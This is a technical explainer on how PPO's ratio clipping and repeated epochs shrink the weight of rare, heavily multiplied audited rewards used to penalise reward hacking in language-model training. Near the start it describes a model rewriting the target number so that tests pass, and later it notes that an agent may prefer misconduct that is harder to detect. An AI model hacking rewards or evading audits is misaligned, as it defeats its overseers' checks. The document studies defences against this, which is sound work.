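# How PPO's ratio clipping limits the influence of rare, heavily weighted audited samples

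## Why does a spot-checked output get a multiplied reward, and how does PPO use it?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is a common optimiser.

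The reward usually comes from a check that is easy to run, such as a set of unit tests, and its scores are sometimes wrong. In Countdown-Code, a test environment built on arithmetic puzzles, a model can rewrite the target number in its own solution file so that the supplied test passes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, call such an output a hack because it passes the weak check and fails a stronger one. The stronger check often exists but takes too many resources to run on every output, so a trainer can run it on a small random sample instead.

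Suppose an expert checks one output in a hundred, and the trainer replaces the usual scorer's score with the expert's for that output. A faulty output that gets 1 from the usual scorer but should get 0 will still get 0.99 on average, so the check removes only one per cent of the error and training keeps favouring the fault. To remove all of the error on average, the trainer must multiply the correction to the checked output's reward by a hundred, which makes up for the ninety-nine outputs the expert didn't check.

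### The spot-check reward

Call the inexpensive score that every output receives the cheap reward, g. Call the reward that the expert's verdict implies the true reward, Y, taking the expert to be right. The audit probability, p, is the chance that a given output goes to the expert, and V records the result of that random draw: 1 if the expert checks the output, 0 if not. The spot-check reward is

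R = g + (V / p) · (Y − g).

An output that escapes the draw keeps its cheap reward. An audited sample, meaning an output that the draw selects, receives the cheap reward plus the correction Y − g divided by p. Statisticians call the division inverse-probability weighting. Its effect on the average takes two lines to derive, holding the output fixed and averaging over the draw alone:

E[R] = (1 − p) · g + p · [g + (Y − g) / p]

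E[R] = g + (Y − g) = Y.

The price is noise. R misses Y by (1/p − 1)(Y − g) when the expert checks the output and by −(Y − g) when the expert does not. Squaring the two misses and weighting them by their probabilities gives

Var(R) = (1/p − 1) · (Y − g)².

Wang (2026) proves both facts as one proposition in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, a study of training with paid verification.

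Take p = 0.01 and a program that passes the cheap tests (g = 1) but does not work (Y = 0). Unaudited, it earns +1. Audited, it earns 1 + (0 − 1)/0.01 = −99. Ninety-nine parts of +1 and one part of −99 average to zero, which is what the program deserves. Applying the two formulas to the same program at other audit probabilities gives:

| Audit probability p | Reward if unaudited | Reward if audited | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
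|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −99 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 0.001 | 1 | −999 | 0 | 31.6 |

The average reward in a single round of training can therefore be far from its expected value. If a model writes 100 such programs and each has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of an audit, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the expert sees none of them. The average reward over the hundred is then +1, the same as it would be without an expert. One audit brings the average to 0, and two bring it to −1.

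Errors in the other direction produce bonuses. A good program that the cheap tests wrongly reject (g = 0, Y = 1) earns 0 when unaudited and 100 when audited. The multiplier only matters when the expert disagrees with the cheap reward, because otherwise Y − g is zero and the audited sample gets its ordinary reward.

Including the cheap scorer's score, g, in the formula reduces the variance of the reward. Without g, a trainer could give audited samples a reward of Y/p and all others 0, and the mean would still be right, but the variance would be (1/p − 1)Y². At p = 0.01, a good program with Y = 1 would then get a reward of 100 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, even if the cheap scorer had scored it correctly. Suppose that all rewards are 0 or 1, half of the outputs deserve a 1, and the cheap scorer is right 95% of the time. At the same p, the audit draw adds an average variance of 49.5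 without g and 4.95 with it.

The derivation requires that every output that might need correcting has some chance of an audit, and that the trainer knows that chance. The chance can vary between outputs, as it does in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), but they warn that their argument does not cover responses with no chance of an audit, or experts who make systematic mistakes. Wang adds that if the cheap reward comes from a learned model, that model must have been fitted on earlier data. This is because the same g appears in both terms in the first line of the derivation. If the trainer refitted the scorer on today's verdicts before scoring today's outputs, an output's g would depend on whether the expert had read it, and the terms would no longer cancel.

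### Surveys and punishments

The weighting came from survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, showed how to estimate a population total when members have unequal chances of being sampled, by dividing each observed value by that member's chance of selection. A household with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being interviewed therefore counts as a hundred households. A related method starts with an easily obtained guess for every member and adds a weighted correction from the few that are sampled. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026), a paper on buying data labels under a budget, attributes this method to Cassel and colleagues in 1976. Machine-learning predictions now serve as the guesses.

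Li and colleagues apply the weighting to audits of individual model outputs. In their Countdown-Code runs, a passing answer earns a reward of 1.2, the target reward for a caught hack is −0.8, and the audit probability is 0.28. A caught hack therefore receives 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94.

Jeremy Bentham had reached a similar rule in legal philosophy much earlier, by reasoning about deterrence. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he observed that the profit of an offence is commonly more certain than the punishment. His seventh rule was that, for the punishment to outweigh the profit, its size must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". For offences that suggest a habit, such as counterfeiting, he wrote that the punishment should also outweigh the profit of similar offences the same person has probably committed undetected. This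 is close to the statistician's idea that one observed case stands for many unobserved ones.

William Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* opens by quoting Bentham's rule and applies it to AI training. It responds to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's question of how to supervise an agent whose misconduct may not show in its output. For example, an agent might write a critical essay using a library too large for its supervisor to read, so the supervisor samples a few books and looks for plagiarism. When detection is possible but improbable, Saunders proposes making the penalty inversely proportional to the probability of detection, so that any action the agent knows to be forbidden has a negative expected reward.

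Saunders also saw side effects. An agent unsure whether its essay resembles some unread book has a reason to avoid common subjects, even when an essay on Shakespeare would be worth more than one on an obscure blog post. It also has a reason to prefer misconduct that is harder to detect. Both effects arise because the probability of detection depends on what the agent does, and the supervisor can only estimate it. In a random spot check, the trainer sets p and makes the draw, so if p is uniform, the agent can't lower its chance of an audit by changing its output.

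The multiplier also has to meet different requirements in the two traditions. A deterrent works as long as the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Saunders notes that a lower-bound estimate of the detection probability still deters known violations, though it makes the penalty larger than necessary. The spot-check reward, however, has to match the true reward on average, so a multiplier that is too large is also an error.

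Large rewards for rare events are difficult for any learning algorithm, but a trainer can sometimes avoid them by presenting the events more often and scaling their rewards down by the same factor. For example, a situation that occurs once in 10,000 episodes with rewards around 1,000 can instead occur once in 100 episodes with rewards around 10, and it contributes the same amount to the average. Auditors can use this method only in part, since they do not know in advance which outputs are faulty. But if some outputs look suspicious, auditing those at p = 0.2 instead of 0.01 cuts the multiplier on their corrections from 100 to 5.

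### From rewards to a gradient

A policy is a model regarded as a probability distribution over outputs. Write π(y) for the probability that the current parameters assign to output y in answer to some prompt. The expected true reward is the sum of π(y)Y(y) over all possible outputs, and training tries to raise it by following its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest. Since the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y),

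∇ Σ π(y) Y(y) = Σ π(y) Y(y) ∇log π(y) = E[Y · ∇log π(y)].

The right-hand side is an average over outputs sampled from the policy, so a trainer can estimate it by generating some outputs, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and taking the mean. This is the simplest form of the policy gradient. A positive reward pushes the output's log-probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size of the reward sets the strength of the push.

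Multiplying the gradient by the raw reward makes updates noisy. If every reward is positive, every sampled output gets pushed up, good or bad, and only the differences in the size of the push separate the good from the bad. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt. The result is the advantage, A, which measures how much better or worse than expected the sample did. A baseline that does not depend on the output leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇log π(y) is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. With a baseline of 0.5, the faulty program from the earlier example has an advantage of +0.5 when unaudited and −99.5 when audited. Its mean advantage is −0.5, the same as if the expert checked every output.

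The same holds for the gradient as a whole. The estimate over n sampled outputs is

(1/n) Σ (Rᵢ − b) · ∇log π(yᵢ),

and each reward Rᵢ appears in it once, multiplied by a quantity that the audit draw does not affect. The expression is linear in the rewards, so averaging over the draws replaces every Rᵢ by Yᵢ. Averaging over the outputs then gives the gradient of the expected true reward. Wang states this result for the plain policy gradient with an output-independent baseline. Moya and colleagues give a parallel proof for the gradient of the probability of hacks, again at a fixed policy, and add that one batch can still yield a direction that fails to reduce hacking.

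Li and colleagues work with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. They prove that inverse-probability weighting gives the same expected gradient as a full audit, as long as the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. Many implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation, which breaks this equality because the advantage is no longer linear in the reward. A very large penalty also increases the standard deviation, so in a group of eight the normalised advantage can never fall below about −2.5, however large the penalty. Every other response in the group, including any hack the audit missed, then receives nearly the same positive advantage.

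Their worked example is a Countdown-Code group with four hacks and four failures. They measure the push towards hacking by summing the hacks' advantages and dividing by the group size. With no audits, the push is +0.468. Auditing every output, with the penalty they chose, reverses it to −0.468. Inverse-probability weighting at p = 0.28 leaves it at +0.016 in expectation, so the correction nearly cancels the push but doesn't reverse it. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step, and caps on the gradient's overall length are also non-linear in the gradient. With either one, an unbiased gradient does not guarantee an unbiased change in the parameters.

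### Ratios, epochs and the clipped objective

The plain policy gradient uses each sample for only one gradient step, while PPO can use it for several. PPO collects a batch from the current policy, splits it into minibatches, and takes one gradient step on each minibatch. One pass over the batch is an epoch, and PPO may make several before it discards the batch and collects a new one. With 512 outputs, minibatches of 128 and four epochs, PPO takes sixteen gradient steps per batch and uses each output in four of them.

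From the second step onwards, the policy being trained differs from the policy that wrote the outputs. PPO keeps track of the difference through the probability ratio,

r = π(y) / π_old(y),

where π_old is the policy that generated the batch. If a token had probability 0.10 at generation and has 0.12 now, r is 1.2. Implementations for language models usually compute a separate ratio for each token of an output. Multiplying the advantage by r corrects for the mismatch, since the average of r · A over samples from the old policy equals the average of A over samples from the new one, with the advantages held fixed. This is inverse-probability weighting a second time: each sample's contribution is divided by the probability with which the old policy produced it.

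Maximising r · A without restraint goes badly. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The unrestrained version averaged −0.39, dragged down by one task on which it ended up far worse than the random policy. The version they recommended averaged 0.82. It maximises

L = E[ min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ],

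where the clip function returns r if r lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the nearer of those two limits if it does not. The constant ε is the clip range, and Schulman and colleagues suggested 0.2. The minimum makes L a lower bound on the unrestrained objective. In practice it means that a sample's gradient becomes zero once r has moved by more than ε in the direction its advantage favours. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) restates the same objective as the standard form for language models and describes the clip as an inexpensive approximation to a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy.

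At the start of an update every ratio is exactly 1, so the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order, and the gradient of r · A is A · ∇log π(y), the ordinary policy gradient. The first gradient step on a fresh batch therefore keeps the spot-check reward's unbiasedness, and the audited program's advantage of −99.5 counts in full. By the later steps, the ratios have already moved. Wang points out that the clipped objective and the repeated epochs introduce bias even when every reward is exact, and claims unbiasedness only for the reward itself. The clipping limits, 1 − ε and 1 + ε, are also the same for an advantage of −99.5 as for one of −0.5.

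## What does ratio clipping limit for a single sample?

For a single sample, the advantage A is fixed, so PPO's clipped objective depends only on the ratio r. If A is positive, the objective equals A times the smaller of r and 1 + ε, so it rises linearly as the sample becomes more probable and goes flat once r reaches 1 + ε. If A is negative, the objective equals A times the larger of r and 1 − ε, so it rises as the sample becomes less probable and goes flat once r falls to 1 − ε.

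### Where the gradient vanishes

The gradient of r is r · ∇log π(y). The sloped part of either shape therefore has the gradient r · A · ∇log π(y), and the flat part has a gradient of zero:

| | r below 1 − ε | r inside the range | r above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | r · A · ∇log π(y) | r · A · ∇log π(y) | 0 |
| A negative | 0 | r · A · ∇log π(y) | r · A · ∇log π(y) |

The objective has no derivative at the corner, which complicates proofs such as those in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) but makes little difference in practice.

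Suppose the clip range is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10 when the old policy generated it. A sample with a positive advantage pushes that probability up until it reaches 0.12, and one with a negative advantage pushes it down until it reaches 0.08. Beyond that point the sample contributes no gradient, even if its advantage is −99.5 rather than −0.5.

The clip acts on one side only. If updates from other samples have lowered r to 0.7 while A is positive, the sample keeps its gradient and can push the ratio back up. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes this as a one-sided trust region. It results from the minimum in PPO's formula. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed the minimum and clipped the ratio directly, so that a sample lost its gradient on both sides of the range. Training failed on all the simulated robotics tasks they tried. The minimum also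 leaves the update unbounded in the bottom right cell of the table, as *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) points out.

At any given r inside the range, the gradient is proportional to A, but it can change a good deal as r moves. A language model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Differentiating r · A with respect to the sampled token's own logit gives A · π(1 − π)/π_old, where π is the token's current probability. Suppose a token starts at probability 0.95 and has a negative advantage. The derivative nearly quadruples in size, from 0.05 · A to 0.19 · A, as the probability falls to 0.76, where the ratio reaches 0.8 and clipping removes the gradient. This calculation covers only one logit, but *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes a similar pattern in PPO, with gradient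 norms that rise before clipping and spikes at intermediate probabilities near 0.5.

### The first step has no cap

PPO's clip has no effect on the first gradient step of an update, when every ratio is still 1, so that step can push a ratio far from 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the possibility of such a large change in one step as a problem with the unclipped objective, and introduces the clip as PPO's answer.

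To illustrate the sizes involved, suppose a policy makes one yes-or-no choice, its only parameter is the logit for the faulty answer, and that answer starts at probability 0.5. The trainer takes one plain gradient step on one audited sample, with a learning rate of 0.04. As for the faulty program discussed earlier, the proxy reward is 1, the true reward is 0 and the baseline is 0.5, so the audited advantage is 0.5 − 1/p.

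| Audit probability p | Advantage if audited | Probability after one step | Ratio after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.498 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | −9.5 | 0.453 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | −99.5 | 0.120 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | −999.5 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000004 |

With a clip range of 0.2, the boundary lies at a probability of 0.40. When the audit probability p is 0.1, the sample is still inside the range after one step and can move further. When p is 0.01, one step lowers the sample's probability by 0.38, nearly four times the 0.10 that the boundary allows, and the clip removes the sample's gradient only after that step. In this example, a single step overshoots the boundary when p is below about 0.05.

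The learning rate matters as much as the audit probability. With a learning rate of 0.004 instead of 0.04, the probability of the sample with an advantage of −99.5 would fall from 0.5 to 0.45, a ratio of 0.90, and the sample would still have a gradient on the next step. In a real run, a cap on the gradient's norm or Adam's rescaling may also shorten the first step.

Once a sample has overshot, its own term in the objective does not bring it back. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that a step can land arbitrarily far outside the region where the gradient is non-zero, and that this can be irreversible. The audited sample at a ratio of 0.24 is in the bottom left cell of the first table, where the gradient is zero, so only updates from other samples can raise its probability again during that batch.

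A sample's influence also depends on when its minibatch is processed, because only the first minibatch is used while r is exactly 1. If a trainer splits 512 outputs into minibatches of 128, PPO takes three gradient steps before it first uses an audited sample in the fourth minibatch. Those steps change the sample's ratio because all outputs share the model's parameters. The sample counts almost in full if its ratio is still near 1, but if similar samples have already moved the ratio past the boundary in its favoured direction, the sample is already saturated and the expert's verdict adds nothing on that pass.

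### How far ratios leave the range

Schulman and colleagues, who introduced the clip, accurately wrote that it "removes the incentive" to move the ratio outside the range. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also distinguishes limiting the objective's incentive from limiting the ratio itself. A ratio can leave the range by overshooting it. The remaining samples also keep changing the parameters, which can push a saturated sample's ratio further out even though that sample contributes nothing to the update.

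Wang and colleagues proved that if the gradient of the whole objective has a positive component in the parameter-space direction that moves a saturated ratio outward, any sufficiently small step along the gradient moves that ratio further from 1. This condition held for 25% to 45% of the more than one million samples they checked, depending on the benchmark task. They name two causes. Different samples can have similar gradients, and an optimiser with momentum carries earlier gradients into later steps. Momentum matters particularly for audits because an audited sample's own large first gradient can keep moving its ratio after the sample has saturated.

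The same researchers trained simulated robots using PPO with a clip range of 0.2, which nominally keeps ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, and measured the ratios at the end of each update. On three tasks, Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, more than 30% of the ratios were outside those limits. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task. Clipping still restrained the policy considerably. When the researchers widened the clip range to 0.6 or removed the clip, the largest ratios were much higher and training failed on all the tasks.

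In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) found a wider spread of ratios on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. At the best-performing clip range, 0.1, the nominal limits were 0.9 and 1.1, but the ratios ranged from about 0.007 to about 4.48, even though the learning rate fell steadily to zero over the run. The spread grew when they made more passes over each batch.

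These older measurements come from robot controllers that drew continuous movements from a bell-shaped distribution. The density at a given movement can change sharply when the curve shifts or narrows, so the figures don't predict how far a language model's token ratios will move outside the range. But neither group used audit multipliers, so the figures do show that ratios can go far outside the range with ordinary advantages.

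A ratio inside the range also does not keep the whole distribution close to the old one. Suppose a policy has three possible tokens with probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and it samples the first. An update could leave that token at 0.10, raise the second to 0.90 and reduce the third to zero, and the sampled token's ratio would still be exactly 1. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that, with three or more actions, keeping one action's ratio inside the range places no upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. So when a penalised output loses probability, the clip does not control which other outputs gain it.

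### Gradient, gain and target ratio

The audit multiplier 1/p increases a sample's gradient and how much the objective can gain from that sample, but it doesn't change the ratio at which the gain stops.

At the start of an update, a sample's term in the objective equals A. Its highest possible value is (1 + ε)A if A is positive and (1 − ε)A if A is negative. In both cases the largest gain is ε times the size of A. The sample reaches that gain at a target ratio of 1 + ε or 1 − ε, and only the sign of A determines which. Here are the numbers for the faulty program that passes the cheap tests and for a good program that the tests wrongly reject, with p = 0.01, a baseline of 0.5 and ε = 0.2:

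| Sample | Advantage, and multiple of ∇log π(y) in the first gradient | Largest gain in the objective | Target ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty program, unaudited | +0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Faulty program, audited | −99.5 | 19.9 | 0.8 |
| Good program, unaudited | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Good program, audited | +99.5 | 19.9 | 1.2 |

For either program, the audit makes the first gradient and the possible gain 199 times as large, and it reverses the gradient's sign. The target ratio moves to the other side of 1 but is still 0.2 away from it. An audited sample can reach its target in fewer steps than an ordinary one, and it can overshoot, but moving past the target doesn't increase the objective any further.

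The size of the advantage still matters when samples conflict. All outputs share the same parameters, so a step that lowers the probability of one program usually changes the probability of others. Until a heavily weighted sample reaches its target, the optimiser will move it closer even if that worsens the objective on many lightly weighted samples. Once the sample reaches its target, moving it further no longer improves the objective, so this trade-off stops immediately.

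Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning*, give this description of PPO a formal basis. They prove that maximising the clipped objective is equivalent to minimising a loss that, for each sample, equals

|A| · |r − (1 + ε · sign(A))|

until the ratio reaches its target, and zero beyond it. The two formulations differ only by a constant. For the audited faulty program, the loss is 99.5 × 0.2 = 19.9 at the start and falls in a straight line to zero at a ratio of 0.8.

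They also ask what the best policy would be if the ratio of every possible action really had to stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The expected advantage is linear in the action probabilities, so the best policy pushes the ratios to their limits, multiplying the probabilities of the better actions by 1 + ε and those of the worse ones by 1 − ε. Because these changes have the same relative size and the new probabilities must still sum to 1, the actions that gain must have held half of the old policy's probability. The dividing line is therefore the median advantage under the old policy. An action's distance from the median doesn't affect the size of its ratio, but it does affect the expected improvement, which is ε times the average distance from the median.

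PPO's target has the same form but uses an advantage measured from the mean, and estimates for the sampled actions only. The sign-based solution also requires a threshold that divides the old probability exactly in half, which is often impossible with few actions. Ao and colleagues give the example of two actions, where the worse one has probability 0.25 and the better one 0.75. With ε = 0.2, the worse action can fall to 0.20, so the better one can rise only to 0.80, a ratio of about 1.07 rather than 1.2. For such cases, Ao and colleagues add a small penalty for approaching the limits, with weight λ, and obtain an optimal ratio of 1 + ε · tanh(Ã/2λ), where Ã is the distance from a softened version of the median. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, this ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε however large the advantage is.

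The theory suggests changing PPO's loss, which is flat beyond the target, so that it rises again there and pushes back any ratio that overshoots. In tests on the standard robotics tasks, the modified loss kept the ratios more stable than PPO did, most clearly on the tasks where it also earned higher rewards. On Hopper, for example, it reached a reward of 3,505, against PPO's 2,498. This change would reduce overshoot by audited samples, but it would still move their ratios to the same target.

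Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, had reached the same loss from a different starting point, the training of classifiers. A classifier that sorts examples into two classes can use the hinge loss, best known from support vector machines. This loss falls as the classifier's output moves towards the correct side, and becomes zero once the output is on that side by a chosen margin. Huang and colleagues showed that the gradient of PPO's clipped objective is the negative of the gradient of

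|A| · max(0, ε − sign(A) · (r − 1)).

Here the sign of A is the correct label, r − 1 is the classifier's output, ε is the margin and the size of A is the weight of the example. Giving one training example a hundred times the weight makes it count a hundred times as much in the loss until it is beyond the margin, and has no further effect after that. An appendix to *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023), a later version of the work, compares the two functions case by case.

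Huang and colleagues cite a lemma to explain why such a loss can improve a policy. If a new policy gives no less probability to every action with a positive advantage, and no more to every action with a negative one, it does at least as well as the old policy from every starting state, regardless of the sizes of the advantages. But the lemma concerns true advantages, so it offers no assurance for updates based on the signs that spot-check rewards produce. These rewards have the right average, but the sign for an individual sample is often wrong. For example, the unaudited faulty program in the table has a positive advantage and a target ratio of 1.2.

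Wang and colleagues observe that the permitted change in a probability is ε times its old value, so clipping most restricts actions that the old policy rarely takes. At ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before it saturates, but a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. A token that starts above 0.833 can never saturate upwards, because a ratio of 1.2 would require a probability above 1. If an expert finds that the token with probability 0.001 was the right one, PPO's objective stops increasing once its probability has risen by 0.0002 in that batch, even if the advantage is +99.5.

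### Tokens and whole responses

The expert judges a whole response, but PPO for language models usually clips each token separately. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective, which averages the clipped token terms over the response. In GRPO, all tokens of a response share one advantage. According to *Holder Policy Optimisation* (2026), token-level clipping is widespread, but several recent methods clip whole sequences instead.

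The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes to individual tokens multiply. If each of 200 tokens reaches a ratio of 1.2, the response becomes 1.2²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10¹⁵, times more likely. This assumes that every token's probability started at or below 0.833, since a higher one would exceed 1 if it rose by a fifth. If each token's ratio falls to 0.8, the response's probability falls to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of its former value. A clip range of 0.2 therefore limits the change in a whole response only very loosely, even if no token's ratio overshoots the range.

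This compounding does not restore the audited response's extra weight, because an ordinary response of the same length has the same target ratio at each token and could move just as far with enough steps. The audit multiplier only affects how soon the tokens reach that ratio.

Tokens in one response also saturate at different times. If the model has just two candidate tokens at some position, with logits that no other position shares, the first gradient step changes the sampled token's log-probability by an amount proportional to A · 2(1 − π)². This change is 2,500 times larger for a token at probability 0.5 than for one at 0.99. Under a large penalty, tokens with probabilities near 0.5 therefore saturate before those with probabilities near 1, such as a closing bracket. The near-certain tokens keep receiving gradient for longer, whether or not they had anything to do with the fault. Real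 networks share parameters between positions, which will make this pattern less distinct.

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, object to token-level ratios on the grounds that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. Correcting for a change of policy requires an average over many samples, they argue, and a single token drawn at each position supplies mostly noise, which accumulates over long responses. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the entire response:

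s = (π(y) / π_old(y))^(1/n),

where n is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The plain product would be hard to clip, because its range grows exponentially with length. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) gives the bounds: if every token's log-ratio lies between −L and L, the product can lie anywhere from e^(−Ln) to e^(Ln), whereas the geometric mean stays between e^(−L) and e^L at any length.

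The clip ranges for the two kinds of ratio cannot be compared directly. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues clipped the GSPO ratio below 0.9997 and above 1.0004. For GRPO, the token-level method they compared it with, they tuned the limits to 0.8 and 1.27. Raising GSPO's limits to the 200th power converts them to limits on the probability of a 200-token response. The gradient vanishes once that response has become about 8% more likely or 6% less likely. For 2,000 tokens, the same limits allow the probability to rise by a factor of about 2.2 or fall by about 45%.

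GSPO clipped roughly 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did. Since no share can exceed 100%, GRPO clipped at most about 1% of its tokens, which suggests that most tokens in ordinary training stay well inside a range of 0.2. GSPO still learned more from the same amount of computation on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the token-level gradients were noisy. Their rewards lay between 0 and 1, and they normalised the advantages within each group of responses, so the comparison included no sample with an advantage near −99.5.

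How much one token can reduce the effect of an expert's verdict on an audited response depends on whether clipping uses token or sequence ratios. Under token-level clipping, a token in a 200-token response that passes its boundary loses its own gradient, and the other 199 keep theirs. Under GSPO, all 200 share one boundary. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives a formula in which changing a few tokens' log-probabilities shifts the logarithm of the sequence ratio by the sum of those changes divided by the response length. If one token in a penalised 200-token response becomes 6% less likely and the rest stay the same, the sequence ratio drops below the boundary of 0.9997 and the whole response stops contributing to the gradient.

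## How does the number of PPO epochs change an audited sample's weight?

The clip does not change an audited sample's target ratio, so how much of the audit multiplier remains depends on how many times PPO uses the sample before discarding the batch. This is measured by the effective weight, which is how far an audited sample moves its own log-probability over the whole batch update, divided by how far an ordinary sample with an advantage of size 1 moves its own. Without a clip, and with small steps, a sample with an advantage of 1/p would have an effective weight of 1/p for any number of epochs.

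### An isolated sample

This derivation is a simplified model, not a published result. It assumes that PPO takes plain gradient steps of a fixed size, that it visits each sample once per epoch, and that updates on other samples don't change the audited sample's probability. It also ignores the factor r in the gradient. For a sample with a positive advantage, r stays between 1 and 1.2 until the sample saturates.

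With learning rate η and minibatches of m samples, one step changes the parameters by (η/m) · A · ∇log π(y) on this sample's account. To first order, the log-probability of y then changes by

c · A, where c = (η/m) · ‖∇log π(y)‖².

The logarithm of the ratio starts at 0 and rises by c · A at each visit. For a positive advantage, the boundary lies at log(1 + ε), which is 0.182 when ε is 0.2. Write n(A) for the number of visits a sample needs to cross it, which is 0.182/(c · A) rounded up. After K epochs the sample has moved by c · A · min(K, n(A)), and its effective weight is

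W(K) = A · min(K, n(A)) / min(K, n(1)).

Suppose an expert finds that the cheap tests wrongly rejected a good program, and p = 0.01 gives that program an advantage of 100. With c = 0.002, the first visit raises the log-ratio by 0.2, which takes r to 1.22, and clipping then stops the sample from moving further. An ordinary sample moves by 0.002 on each visit. The audited sample's effective weight is therefore 0.2/0.002 = 100 after one epoch, 0.2/0.008 = 25 after four and 0.2/0.02 = 10 after ten. The audited sample keeps its full movement of 0.2, but its effective weight falls because the ordinary samples continue to move.

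With a smaller step, the audited sample takes several visits to saturate and the decline starts later. At c = 0.0005 it moves 0.05 per visit and saturates on the fourth. At c = 0.0002 it moves 0.02 per visit and saturates on the tenth.

| Epochs | Effective weight, c = 0.002 | Effective weight, c = 0.0005 | Effective weight, c = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
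| 10 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last row stays slightly above 1 because the audited sample's final step overshoots to 0.2, while the ordinary sample stops just past 0.182.

A smaller step preserves the weight only because the policy learns less from every sample in the batch. Ten epochs at c = 0.0002 move an ordinary sample's log-probability by 0.002, the same distance as one epoch at c = 0.002, and the effective weight is 100 in both cases. Apart from overshoot, the effective weight cannot exceed 0.182 / (K · c), where K · c is the distance an ordinary sample moves over the whole batch. If that distance is 0.01, the ceiling is about 18, whether the trainer audits one output in a hundred or one in a thousand. Auditing less often with a larger multiplier then doesn't move the audited sample any further, unless a single step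 carries it far past the clipping boundary.

The number of minibatches also affects the weight, through m. If a trainer splits a batch into eight minibatches instead of processing it whole, and keeps the learning rate the same, each step averages over an eighth as many samples. This makes c eight times as large, so the weight starts to fall after fewer epochs.

### From one gradient step to many epochs

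The clip has no effect when PPO takes one gradient step per batch, because every ratio is still 1. An audited sample therefore keeps its full weight of 1/p, and the gradient is unbiased. However, the model must generate new outputs for every step. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with one step per batch in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

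If PPO runs one epoch split into several minibatches, it still visits each sample only once. Before that visit, only updates on other samples can change the audited sample's ratio. In the isolated model, the ratio does not change before the visit, so the effective weight is still 100.

In a real network, the result depends on which samples came earlier. Suppose the batch contains many near-copies of the good program that the tests wrongly reject. The unaudited copies have negative advantages, so they lower the program's probability and leave the audited copy more room below the upper boundary. Another audited copy raises the probability. At c = 0.002, the first audited copy would take the ratio of an identical second one to 1.22, which is past the boundary, so the second copy would add nothing to the update if it is in a later minibatch. Correctly scored good programs that resemble the audited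 one also raise the probability, but in much smaller steps.

Ratios can also jump after a single update for reasons unrelated to the reward. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and a small change in the parameters can alter which ones it selects. Zheng and colleagues found that after each gradient update to a 48-layer Qwen model, about 10% of the experts activated for a given response differed from those the old policy had activated. Token ratios then fluctuated so much that GRPO did not converge properly. Their earlier remedy was to record the old policy's choice of experts and reuse it when computing the new probabilities.

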